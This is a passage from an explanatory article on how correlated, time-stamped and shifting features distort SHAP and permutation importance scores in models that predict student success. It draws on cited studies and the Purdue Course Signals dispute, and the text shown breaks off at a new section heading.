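Attendance, algebra and credit load were clearly strong predictors. In a model with dozens of features, it can be hard to tell which predictors are strong, because school records measure the same things several times over. For example, students who do their homework also tend to log in more often, attend more classes and score higher on quizzes. A model can predict well from many combinations of these features, so the importance of each one depends partly on which combination the model uses and partly on how the analyst measures importance.

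### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a university stores every student's homework average in two systems, and a model receives both copies, X₁ and X₂. Both measure points above the class average and have a variance of 1. Each additional homework point corresponds to exactly two more exam points, so the models 2X₁, X₁ + X₂ and 2X₂ all predict every exam score perfectly. Testing on new students could not distinguish the models, because the two copies always match.

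The table gives the importance of X₁ and X₂ in each model. The SHAP values are for a student one point above average in homework. The last two columns show how much the mean squared error rises when the analyst shuffles one copy, or removes it and retrains the model.

| Model | Standard SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Shuffling one copy | Removing one copy and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 8 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
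| X₁ + X₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| 2X₂ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 0 |

Every figure is correct for its method, so an analyst could truthfully describe X₁ as the only important feature, as one of two equally important features, or as useless. Removing either copy leaves the error unchanged because the other replaces it, but removing both would raise the error by 4.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

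The two SHAP columns differ because SHAP needs to know what the model would predict from only some of the features, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. For a group of known features *S*, with all the others written as *S̄*, they are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Suppose the analyst knows a student's attendance and has to fill in the homework score. **Interventional SHAP**, the standard version in the table, draws homework scores from all students, regardless of attendance. **Conditional SHAP**, also called observational SHAP, draws them from students with the same attendance. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same importance scores.

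Suppose a model predicts 2X₁, and the analyst knows only that X₂ is 1. Interventional SHAP fills in X₁ with its average of 0, so the prediction stays at 0 and X₂ gets no credit. Conditional SHAP infers from the correlation that X₁ must also be 1, so the prediction rises to 2. It then averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added, which gives each a value of 1 even though the model never uses X₂.

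Ordinary correlation has a similar effect. Suppose X₁ is now homework and X₂ is attendance, both in standard deviations from the average, with a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.6. The model is still 2X₁, so it predicts an average exam score for a student whose homework is average and whose attendance is one standard deviation above average. Interventional SHAP assigns zero to both features. Conditional SHAP assigns +0.6 to attendance and −0.6 to homework, because this student's homework is worse than their attendance would suggest. A tutor may find that informative, but may also wrongly conclude that the model rewards attendance.

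"Interventional" here means that the analyst intervenes on the numbers that go into the model, not on students. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates a person's real features from the algorithm's inputs and makes no assumption about how the real features affect one another.

### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. These are hard to estimate, so their general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, treated features as independent, which in effect produced interventional values. Researchers then disagreed about whether this shortcut was a mistake.

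In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and they extended KernelSHAP to estimate how features depend on one another. Later that year, Janzing and colleagues replied that the independence shortcut was the right definition and that such improvements were flawed. Their main example resembles the model 2X₁, in which conditional SHAP assigns importance to a copy of X₁ that the model ignores.

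Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For example, someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works. The researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. Predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, since changing a feature that the model ignores does not affect its prediction. The test did not measure whether anyone repaid a loan.

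Biologists care less about a particular model than about which genes affect a disease. Chen and colleagues took real gene data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a regression that gives many features a weight of exactly zero and tends to keep only a few from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it gave some of the credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Interventional SHAP did about as well when they used an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. This second approach took seconds, whereas computing conditional SHAP took six hours.

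A course team is usually closer to the biologist's position, since it wants to learn about students. But the simulated response depended only on genes in the data, so no unrecorded confounder could distort the ranking. Even biologists use such a ranking only to select genes for further testing.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider both versions seriously flawed. Conditional SHAP values depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose attendance adds 6 points to a student's predicted score and quizzes, which are independent of attendance, add 4. If the university records attendance twice, by register and by door swipe, conditional SHAP gives each record 3 points, and quizzes rank first. If attendance and quizzes were correlated, even the combined total for the two attendance records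 could change. Some versions of SHAP use a causal graph to assign credit among features, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge.

A different problem with interventional values is that they depend on the model's predictions for unrealistic combinations of features. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which a model made discriminatory predictions about real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so KernelSHAP's explanations made the model look fair.

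### Predictions for impossible students

Permutation importance has the same weakness. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model includes gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Shuffling login counts would create students who never logged in but submitted every online quiz. In the Zambian data, the second-ranked predictor was a combined feature built from the first, the early quiz and test average. Shuffling only that average would produce students with one average in its own column and a different one inside the combined feature.

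The training data contain no such students, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences in a simulation with ten features and known weights. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. In both random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks, the correlated pair had higher importance scores than the other three features with the same weight, and often higher than a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model kept the right order, because it extrapolates along the same straight line that produced the data.

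A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a random forest. The outcome depended on only one feature, but a second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Shuffling the second feature often paired a high value of one with a low value of the other. The forest had no examples near these pairs, so some trees based their predictions on students with high values of both, and other trees on students with low values of both. Changing the second feature therefore changed the forest's prediction, which made this irrelevant feature appear important.

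SHAP can go wrong in the same way. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with interactions to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. The model explained about 92% of the variation in prices not used to fit it, but this accuracy did not prevent extreme SHAP values. For one house, with an actual value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the SHAP value for property tax was 448, because the calculation included predictions of around −1,000 for unrealistic houses. The problem was much milder for a random forest trained on the same data, so its severity depends on the model.

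Analysts can avoid impossible cases by shuffling a feature only among students who are otherwise similar, or by removing it and training a new model. Both methods measure only what a feature adds to the others, so they rank correlated features lower. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the effect for Hooker and Mentch's ten features. When the correlated pair had a correlation of 0.9, the importance of each feature in it fell from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of a feature with half their weight. Ordinary shuffling had ranked the same pair too high.

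### Steady predictions and changing lists

Correlated features can also make the choice of variables unstable. In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) divided survey data on American homes into ten parts and fit a lasso to each part to predict house values. The ten models predicted about equally well but selected different variables. When two variables carry similar information, chance variation in the data can determine which one the lasso keeps. A dean who treats one model's list as the factors that matter could get a different list from another sample of the same university's students.

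Different explanation methods can produce different lists of important features for the same model. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network for each of five online courses from a Swiss university, using weekly records of how 19,805 students watched videos and took quizzes. They explained predictions for 100 students per course with five methods: LIME, two ways of computing SHAP, and two counterfactual methods (DiCE and CEM).

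When the researchers plotted the importance scores by similarity, the scores clustered by explanation method, not by course. For a signal processing course, the five methods' top-five lists included 13 different features. LIME assigned all the importance to the second half of the course, while CEM also assigned importance to behaviour in the first week. A course team could therefore have decided to revise the final weeks or the first one, depending on which method it used.

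The two SHAP methods agreed closely, but this is weak confirmation because they estimate nearly the same quantity. The other methods define importance differently, so some disagreement is legitimate, and the study did not measure how much of it came from correlated features. Swamy and colleagues also checked three methods against the signal-processing course's prerequisite map. All three gave some weight to week 4 when explaining results in week 5, which builds on it. LIME missed the two prerequisite weeks for week 9. The method may have been at fault, or the model may have predicted week 9 without using those weeks.

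Such disagreement is also common outside education. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

Even a single method used consistently can mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) studied methods whose scores add up to the prediction and combine linearly across models, as SHAP's do. They proved that for fairly flexible models, these methods can fail to beat random guessing at revealing how the model behaves, such as whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. The theorem does not show that they usually fail.

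Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of the gap, with only one feature and therefore no correlation. The prediction is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1, the prediction reaches its maximum of 2, and since the average prediction is 0, the SHAP value is +2. A user might conclude that x should be raised further, but any change would lower the prediction. Course load could easily work like this if both very light and very heavy loads predict failure. An analyst who wants to know how one more course would affect the prediction should add it to the input and rerun the model.

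### What a score of zero means

Zero importance can mean several things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sets out the main definitions and shows when they agree. The table applies them to the model X₁ + X₂ with its two copies of homework, and to a course where motivation affects results only through quiz scores, which the model already has.

| Kind of importance | What zero means | One copy of homework | Motivation |
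|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Results do not vary with the feature | Not zero | Not zero |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information to the others | Zero | Zero |
| Predictive | The best model of a given type predicts as well without it | Zero | Zero, if the type is flexible enough |
| Functional | Changing the input never changes the model's output | Not zero | Zero, if the model relies only on quizzes |
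| Causal | Changing the feature for students does not change results | Unknown from the records | Not zero |

A zero in the second or third row is therefore no reason to drop a motivation programme, and a zero in the first row is not conclusive either. For example, suppose students pass if they have either a tutor or a study group, but fail if they have both or neither. If half the students have a tutor and half, independently, have a study group, then neither feature alone is associated with passing, but together they determine whether a student passes.

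The definitions of importance agree only under particular conditions. For example, if someone assigns a feature at random, as in an experiment, its marginal importance is zero exactly when its causal importance is zero.

A method's score may also not match the definition of importance behind it. Raskutti and colleagues point out that SHAP averages a feature's contributions over many groups of other features, so positive and negative contributions can cancel to zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses constructed examples to prove that exact SHAP-type values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction while being nonzero for an irrelevant one. The proof does not establish how often this happens in real data.

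Limited data make scores of zero even harder to interpret. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, six features came in three highly correlated pairs, and all six contributed to the outcome. Removing one feature at a time and retraining the model gave these six such small scores that, with 500 cases, they were hard to distinguish from twelve irrelevant features. Shuffling each feature's values instead of removing the feature gave all six high scores.

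### What analysts can do

Grouping overlapping features solves the problem of the duplicated homework score. The two copies together have a SHAP value of 2 in all three models, under both versions of SHAP, and removing both always raises the error by 4. Aas and colleagues propose combining SHAP values for groups of dependent features, and Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated pairs together and then retraining. A course team would see one score for "regular study" instead of separate scores for logins, homework and attendance. The team would not learn which of the three to change, but it could not have reliably learned that from the separate scores either. Grouping works less well when the groups themselves are correlated.

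Analysts can also report the range of importance across models that predict about equally well, as Fisher and colleagues recommend. For the homework copies, the shuffling score for X₁ ranges from 0 to 8. A range that wide shows readers that the data do not determine whether a good model needs the feature.

Reports should also name the variant of SHAP used. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to their assumptions, including how the method treats absent features and what it compares the prediction with. Naming the software may not be enough, because the SHAP library's method for tree models changed to the interventional variant, as Janzing and colleagues note.

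Some analysts instead check the **variance inflation factor** (VIF) and proceed if it is below 5 for every feature. For feature *j*,

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where *R²ⱼ* is the share of the feature's variation that a linear regression on the other features can explain. The VIF measures how much correlation inflates the variance of a regression coefficient. A value below 5 means only that the other features explain less than 80% of this one, so two features with a correlation of 0.89 would pass. The correlated pair in Hooker and Mentch's simulation has a VIF of about 4.9, and random forests and neural networks still misranked it. In the example where conditional SHAP credited unused attendance, the VIF is less than 1.6.

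The VIF also misses curved relationships. Suppose a model has two features, one with values spread symmetrically around zero and the other its square. The first determines the second completely, yet both have a VIF of 1. And the VIF cannot detect a confounder that the university never recorded.

### The decisions that distorted scores invite

Each distortion can lead a course team or a dean towards a different mistake.

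| What happens to the scores | The mistake it invites |
|---|---|
| Several measures of one factor share the credit, so each ranks low | Neglecting regular study in favour of something the records measure only once |
| One of several similar measures takes all the credit | Making logins compulsory when homework would have predicted just as well |
| Conditional SHAP credits a feature the model ignores | Telling a student that better attendance will improve a prediction that does not use it |
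| Shuffling exaggerates correlated features | Spending on these features ahead of a separate one with a larger weight |
| Removing features one at a time makes each look unnecessary | Dropping both homework and quizzes because the model predicts well without either one |
| Different methods produce different lists | Choosing the list that supports a change staff already wanted |

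## What the importance of a time-stamped feature means

Many of the correlated features in school records are recorded in a fixed order, such as week-1 homework before week-3 homework. An early result can affect a later one, and a model can use only the results that exist when it makes its prediction. A feature can therefore rank first in importance for a prediction made in October and last for one made in December, even if its effect on students never changes.

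### A chain of homework scores

Suppose that each homework in a course builds on the one before, and the exam builds on the third:

$$H_2 = 0.8H_1 + \text{noise} \qquad H_3 = 0.8H_2 + \text{noise} \qquad Y = 0.9H_3 + \text{noise}$$

All the scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise terms are independent. If the course team raises a student's first homework score by one point, the second rises by 0.8, the third by 0.64 and the exam by 0.576 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9).

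A linear model that has all three scores gives H₃ a weight of 0.9 and the other two a weight of 0. This is the best possible prediction, because H₁ affects the exam only through the later scores, which are mediators. Shuffling H₁ would not reduce the model's accuracy, and standard SHAP would give it a value of 0 for every student.

An analyst who fits a new model after each homework gets a different ranking every time:

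| Prediction made after | Weight on H₁ | Weight on H₂ | Weight on H₃ | Exam variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.576 | Not yet available | Not yet available | 33% |
| Week 2 | 0 | 0.72 | Not yet available | 52% |
| Week 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 81% |

Each week the newest score has all the importance, while the effect of the first homework stays at 0.576. The last ranking correctly puts H₃ first, since a point on H₃ adds more to the exam score than a point on H₁. But a team that took H₁'s zero importance to mean "no effect" might drop the first homework and lower exam scores.

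The week-1 model happens to give the true effect of H₁, but early models are not reliable either. Suppose that in another course, homework has no effect on the exam. The three scores reflect only preparation from before the course, *P*. Each score equals 0.8*P* plus noise, and the exam equals 0.72*P* plus noise. The week-1 model again gives H₁ a weight of 0.576 (0.8 × 0.72). A model with all three scores combines them as noisy measurements of preparation and gives each a weight of about 0.25.

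| | Homework builds on homework | Homework only records preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on H₁ after week 1 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Weight on H₁ after week 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Effect on the exam of raising H₁ by one point | 0.576 | 0 |

The two models are identical after week 1. After week 3, the first homework has some importance only in the model for the course where it has no effect.

### How rankings change during a course or a year

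In real data, importance rankings also shift towards the newest results. For *Improving Early Dropout Detection in Undergraduate Students* (2024), Chow trained three models on the records of 4,424 students at a Portuguese polytechnic. The first used what the institution knew at admission, the second added first-semester results, and the third added second-semester results and whether students had paid their fees.

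At admission, the features with the highest SHAP importance were holding a scholarship, age and gender. After one semester, the number of course units passed and the average grade ranked above them. After two, the second-semester values of those two measures ranked highest. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged students who drop out with the share of dropouts flagged, rose from 0.68 at admission to 0.80 after one semester and 0.85 after two. The two shares that Chow reports imply lower F1 scores, of about 0.62, 0.74 and 0.80, but a similar improvement.

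Scholarships may still help students even as their importance declines. If a scholarship lets a student work fewer paid hours and pass more units, the number of units passed mediates the scholarship's effect, and importance shifts to it. If the polytechnic awards scholarships to students who would have stayed anyway, even the scholarship's high rank at admission exaggerates its effect. The three rankings are compatible with both explanations.

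Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, found a similar shift within single courses. They used a public dataset of 32,593 enrolments at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, and trained new models every week. In one of their models, the total number of clicks on the course website accounted for 57% of the importance on day 7. By day 56, the average assessment score accounted for 62%. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) likewise found that recent behaviour was a much stronger indicator of assignment performance than past behaviour.

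Analysts who handle time differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same records. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) explained eight models of the Open University data and found that the most important group of features in each concerned students' activity or the week of the course, not their background. The paper adds that early activity does not by itself explain why students drop out. But *AI-Driven Early Warning Systems for Student Success* (Kaushal and Mall, 2025) attributed 68% of the importance to background features and only 1.3% to clicks, and concluded that background information is enough for an early prediction.

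Kaushal and Mall left assessment scores out of their decision tree. They trained it once, on records of complete courses, then applied it to the records available in week 2, week 4 and so on. Their importance scores therefore describe a full-course model, not an early prediction. Even for that model, 1.3% seems too low for clicks. The share of unsuccessful students whom the tree flagged fell from 83% in week 2 to 68% in week 20. Clicks were the only one of its 11 features that changed during a course, so the growing click totals must have changed many of the predictions.

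### Forty-two scores in one course

*Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction* (Lu, Rajendra and colleagues, 2026) tracked rankings score by score through a data structures and algorithms course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The data covered 244 students from four semesters. Each student had 42 scores in date order, from 14 homeworks, 13 online activities, 13 lab exercises, a midterm and a final exam.

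The researchers trained a recurrent neural network to predict whether a student would finish with at least a C. This type of network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. They developed it on the first three semesters and tested it on the 67 students in the fourth. In week 9, after 24 scores, it flagged 19 of the 24 students who finished below a C and one of the 43 who did not.

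The researchers explained the predictions at each score from the fifth to the last, using a version of SHAP for neural networks and DiCE, which generates several counterfactual explanations for each student. A score ranks high in DiCE if many of the counterfactuals change it. The researchers compared the rankings by rank correlation, which averages about 0 when two rankings are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
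|---|---|
| SHAP during the semester and SHAP at the end | Rises from about 0.2 to about 0.4 |
| DiCE during the semester and DiCE at the end | Starts near 0.55 and stays around 0.6 |
| SHAP and DiCE at the same point | Falls to about 0.2 |

An instructor who waits for more scores will get a somewhat steadier ranking from each method, but the two rankings will agree less.

The steadiness of the rankings is also limited. Lu and colleagues report that the overlap between each method's early and final lists approaches 100%, but it must reach 100% once the early list includes all 42 scores. After 20 scores, the measure is the share of the first 20 assessments that appear in the final top 20. Random rankings would give an overlap of 48% (20 out of 42), and both methods gave about half. DiCE's rankings for single students also matched its overall ranking in only about one position out of 42, as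 expected from a random order.

The researchers shortlisted assessments whose rank stayed high and changed little through most of the semester, using the midterm as the benchmark. Both methods selected Homeworks 1 to 4 and 6.

These scores are part of the grade that the model predicts. Homework counts for 40% of the grade and the two exams for another 40%, and after the 42nd score the network has received every component of the grade. Extra marks on Homework 1 directly raise the final grade, whether or not the student has learned more. But the grading formula cannot explain why early homework ranks above late homework, because all 14 homeworks have the same weight, just under 3% of the grade each.

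Early homework may teach skills that the rest of the course requires, or its scores may mainly reflect how well prepared students were when they arrived. The first homework in the simple chain lost its importance once later scores were available. The early homeworks in Milwaukee stayed important even then, which fits the preparation example better.

The training method may also have favoured early scores. In each round, the researchers trained the network on every partial sequence, from one score up to all 42. Homework 1 appeared in 41 of those sequences and Homework 14 in only two. Lu and colleagues argue that a shared artefact is unlikely because such different explanation methods agree. However, both methods explain the same network, so both would reflect any bias it acquired in training.

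An instructor could reasonably use the shortlist to decide which early homework to check and which students to contact, but the shortlist does not justify rewriting early homework or giving it more weight in the grade. Lu and colleagues say that agreement between the methods should increase confidence in an assessment's role in the prediction, but is not evidence of a causal effect.

The researchers suggest directing tutoring towards the assessments that both methods pick out for a student, then checking whether later predictions improve. But the predictions would also improve if a tutor simply helped the student get better homework marks. Results on an exam the student takes alone would be a better test. The researchers leave trials with instructors to future work.

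### Records made after a student has left

A model can seem to predict dropout early because its features contain information from after the prediction date. Researchers call this **temporal leakage**. An obvious case is the engineering dropout model in which an indicator of dropout ranked first, but many cases are harder to spot. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) gives the example of "total enrolled terms", which reveals how long a student stayed if the analyst counts it over the full record. *When Administrative Networks Fail* adds that enrolment status and remedial actions are often consequences of failure.

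Lê and colleagues measured the effect leakage can have by deliberately adding later records to models meant to predict on day 7. Given one successful and one unsuccessful student, their best model without leakage rated the successful one higher about 72% of the time. With all the later records, the figure was 97%, and leaked assessment records alone raised it to 96%. A university that bought the leaky model would find it far less accurate in the second week of term, because those assessments would not yet have taken place.

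To prevent this, Lê and colleagues delete records dated after the prediction from each table before they combine tables or calculate totals. If an analyst adds up clicks for the whole course before applying the cut-off, the total still includes future clicks. Dates can also be incomplete. The Open University data show when students submitted work but not when they received their marks, so the researchers had to assume that each mark was available on the day of submission. *Regularity as Structural Amplifier, Not Trap* (2025) recommends using a variable only if the institution could have observed it by the time of the prediction.

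Even when features are dated correctly, some students have in effect left before the prediction is made. In Chow's data, a student who quit during the first semester would pass no units in the second and might stop paying fees. Both features would then predict dropout very well because they partly record it, and making second-semester courses easier to pass would not bring these students back. Chow recommends continuous monitoring of recent results to identify students early, but second-semester results come too late for this group.

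Da Silva and colleagues reduce this problem in some of their models by giving each student one row of data per week and ending the rows when the student withdraws. The model then estimates

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \geq t, x_t)$$

where *T* is the week of withdrawal and *xₜ* is what the university knows in week *t*. This is the chance that a student who is still enrolled will withdraw that week, so students who have already withdrawn no longer count as correct predictions. The remedy is incomplete because a student may stop studying weeks before withdrawing officially. In that case, a lack of recent clicks would still be a record of leaving and not a warning of it.

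### Course Signals and the students who stayed

Students who stay at university longer have more time to take courses, see advisers and visit the library. A count of any of these will predict graduation even if none of them helps. Purdue University appears to have overlooked this when it evaluated Course Signals, one of the first well-known early warning systems. The software combined students' grades, online activity and background into a red, yellow or green light for each course, and instructors used it to send students advice.

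In a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, Purdue staff compared students by how many courses with Course Signals they had taken:

| Courses with Course Signals | Students | Still enrolled after one year | Still enrolled after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.6% | 93.2% |

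The next year, Purdue announced that taking two such courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48% (Straumsheim, 2013, *Student retention software comes under microscope*). Matthew Pistilli, a Purdue researcher, called two courses "the magic number" and suggested that students were more likely to change their habits after hearing the same advice from two instructors.

Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology, offered another explanation in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), on the blog Hapgood. Suppose a quarter of courses use Course Signals. A student who takes four courses and then leaves has about a 26% chance of having taken at least two that use it. (Caulfield's post gives 16%, but its other figures imply 26%.) A student who stays for a second semester and takes ten courses in all has about a 76% chance.

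Applying these chances to 1,000 hypothetical students shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose 200 leave after one semester, 800 stay, and the software has no effect on anyone.

| Courses with Course Signals | Students who leave | Students who stay | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 63 | About 45 | 42% |
| One | About 84 | About 150 | 64% |
| Two or more | About 52 | About 605 | 92% |

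Software that did nothing would therefore seem to more than double retention. Alfred Essa, of the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, ran a fuller simulation in which students randomly received chocolates instead of taking courses with Course Signals. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that students with more chocolates stayed longer, because staying longer gave them more chances to receive one.

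Purdue's own data provided further evidence. Among students who entered in 2007, when few courses used the software, those who took one such course had much higher retention than those who took none. Among students who entered in 2009, there was no such difference. Caulfield (2013), in *Purdue Course Signals Data Issue Explainer*, argues that this change is hard to explain if the software caused the earlier difference. It is easier to explain if more courses used the software by 2009, because even students who left early would then often have taken one.

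A fairer comparison would take only students who finished their first year and check how many began the second. Caulfield proposed this in *A Simple Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue* (2013), along with adjusting for the number of courses taken. Pistilli defended the original figures as "a straightforward analysis of retention rates" but agreed that more research was needed.

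The criticism does not apply to Purdue's comparisons of grades within a course. In psychology, for example, 14% of students received a D or an F with Course Signals, compared with 19% in an earlier semester under the same professor. Those results are more credible, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems* later concluded that nobody had proved or disproved a long-term effect. The blog also reported that Purdue was still promoting the graduation claim two years after the criticism.

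A university can repeat Purdue's mistake by giving a predictive model a count that covers a student's whole time there, such as total tutoring sessions. Students who stay longer can attend more sessions, so the count would probably rank high in importance, and a dean might expand tutoring because of it. Counting only sessions in the first month, among students still enrolled at the end of that month, would remove most of the advantage that comes from staying longer.

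### When low grades bring help

Counting sessions over a fixed period does not make the comparison fair if staff offer tutoring to students who are already struggling. Many support programmes work this way. For example, Canaan, Fischer and colleagues (2024) evaluated group coaching for first-year students whose grades had put them on academic probation. Students who receive such help usually have worse prospects than other students, so effective help can look useless or harmful.

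Suppose that, without help, students with low early homework scores average 45 on the exam and everyone else averages 65. The college then tutors all the low scorers, which raises their average to 55. In the new records, tutored students score 10 points lower than the others, although tutoring added 10 points. The framework at the United Arab Emirates University had the same problem, because low marks triggered its remedial actions.

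The tutoring also makes early homework look less important. The exam gap between low and high homework scorers has fallen from 20 points to 10, so a model trained on the new records will rely less on homework. Staff might conclude that early homework is no longer a useful warning and stop using it to assign tutors, which would return the gap to 20 points.

Adjusting for grades becomes harder if the college offers help more than once. Suppose tutoring in week 3 improves a student's quiz mark in week 6, and students with low marks get tutoring in week 7. To estimate the effect of the week-7 tutoring, an analyst must adjust for the quiz mark. But the mark is also a mediator for the week-3 tutoring, so adjusting for it removes the part of that tutoring's effect that comes through the mark. A single ranking therefore cannot give the full effect of both rounds.

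The analyst can estimate the two effects separately, using only the records that staff had when they assigned each round of tutoring. An unrecorded reason for choosing students, such as an instructor noticing who looked unhappy in class, would still bias the comparison. When there are too few tutors for everyone with low early grades, the college could avoid this bias by choosing among those students by lottery.

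## Whether importance patterns carry over to other courses, schools and years

An **importance shift** is any difference in a factor's importance between courses, universities or yearly intakes. For example, if a college starts tutoring its low scorers, early homework may be less important the next year, even though the homework itself hasn't changed. Even if attendance correctly ranks first in one department and ninth in another, it may still matter in both.

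### The same effect at two different ranks

Suppose that in two courses, every class a student attends adds half a point to the exam score. Attendance is independent of the other features, and a linear model has estimated its effect correctly in each course. A student's SHAP value for attendance is then 0.5 times the difference between that student's attendance and the average. The feature's importance is the average size of these values:

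$$\text{importance}_j = |\beta_j| \times \text{average of } |x_j - \bar{x}_j|$$

Here *βⱼ* is the model's weight on feature *j*, *xⱼ* is a student's value and *x̄ⱼ* is the average value.

In both courses, persuading a student to come to one more class would add half a point. The first course requires attendance, so students are typically only one class away from the average, and attendance has an importance of 0.5. The second does not require it, and students are typically five classes away, so attendance has an importance of 2.5. If quiz marks have an importance of 1.5 in both courses, they rank above attendance in the first and below it in the second, even though one more class would have the same effect in each.

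Permutation importance magnifies differences in spread between courses, because the error added by shuffling a feature grows with the square of its spread. If attendance has the same pattern of variation in two courses but is spread five times as widely in the second, its importance there is 25 times as large.

The team running the first course might see that attendance ranks low and drop the attendance requirement, even though the requirement caused the low rank. Equal importance scores can mislead too. Attendance would also score 2.5 in a course where each class added 2.5 points and students were typically one class away from the average, but attending one more class would add five times as many points there.

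### Four sources of an importance shift

| Source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different spread | Only one course requires attendance | Apply the old model, unchanged, to the new students |
| Different relation to the outcome | Attending adds less where lectures are also online | Retrain on the new students and compare how much one more class changes the prediction |
| Different correlated features | Only one course records homework | Refit both models on the features that both courses record, and score overlapping features as a group |
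| Retraining noise | Chance differences between samples of similar students | Retrain repeatedly on samples of the same size from one course |

The check for spread works because the model's weights stay fixed. With fixed weights, a feature's standard SHAP importance in a linear model can change only if the feature's spread changes. In a flexible model, it can also change because the new students' values fall in a range where predictions change more steeply with the feature.

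When a model is retrained on a second course, the slope may differ because students learn less from classes there, or because a confounder such as preparation is weaker. A different slope therefore does not prove that the effect is different.

A feature's importance can shift between models even if the feature has no effect, because it is correlated with one that does. Suppose homework raises exam scores by one point per standard deviation, attendance has no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Attendance then has a weight of 0.6 in a model that leaves out homework and 0 in a model that includes both.

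The variation in rankings from retraining a model is the baseline for the other checks. If rankings from two samples of the same intake differ as much as rankings from two different intakes, the analyst has no evidence that the intakes differ.

### From one course to another

Researchers who study records from course websites once hoped to find predictors of success that would work almost anywhere, but early results were disappointing, as Saqr, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is there order in the mess?*. In 2008, Finnegan, Morris and Lee examined 22 courses in three academic fields and found that none of eight measures of online participation predicted achievement in all three. In 2016, Gašević and colleagues studied nine first-year courses, from biology to marketing. Some predictors were significant in individual courses but not in a model of all nine together, while others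 were significant in the combined model but not in individual courses.

In *Predicting student performance from LMS data* (2017), Conijn and colleagues compared 17 first-year courses at one institution. The results varied strongly even though the courses were in closely related subjects, such as mathematics and physics, so different subjects were not the only reason for the variation. Website data added little to predictions once grades earned during the course were available.

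However, counting significant predictors exaggerates such differences, because a feature can have the same coefficient in two courses but be significant only in the larger one. Saqr and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling correlations from 50 offerings of 15 healthcare courses at Qassim University in Saudi Arabia. All the courses used the same teaching method, in which small groups discussed a weekly problem in person and online. For each measure, the researchers calculated the average correlation with the final grade and the range in which the correlation would probably fall in another course of this kind.

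| Measure | Average correlation | Likely range in a similar course |
|---|---|---|
| All learning-related clicks | 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.74 |
| Contributions to the forum | 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.77 |
| Days on which the student viewed a lecture | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.67 |
| Lecture views | 0.28 | −0.05 to 0.54 |

Most of the measures will probably correlate with better grades in the next course, but how strongly is hard to predict. Total clicks might account for between 5% and 55% of the variation in grades (correlations of 0.22 and 0.74, squared). Part of this range may arise because correlations tend to be smaller where students behave more alike.

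### From one year to the next

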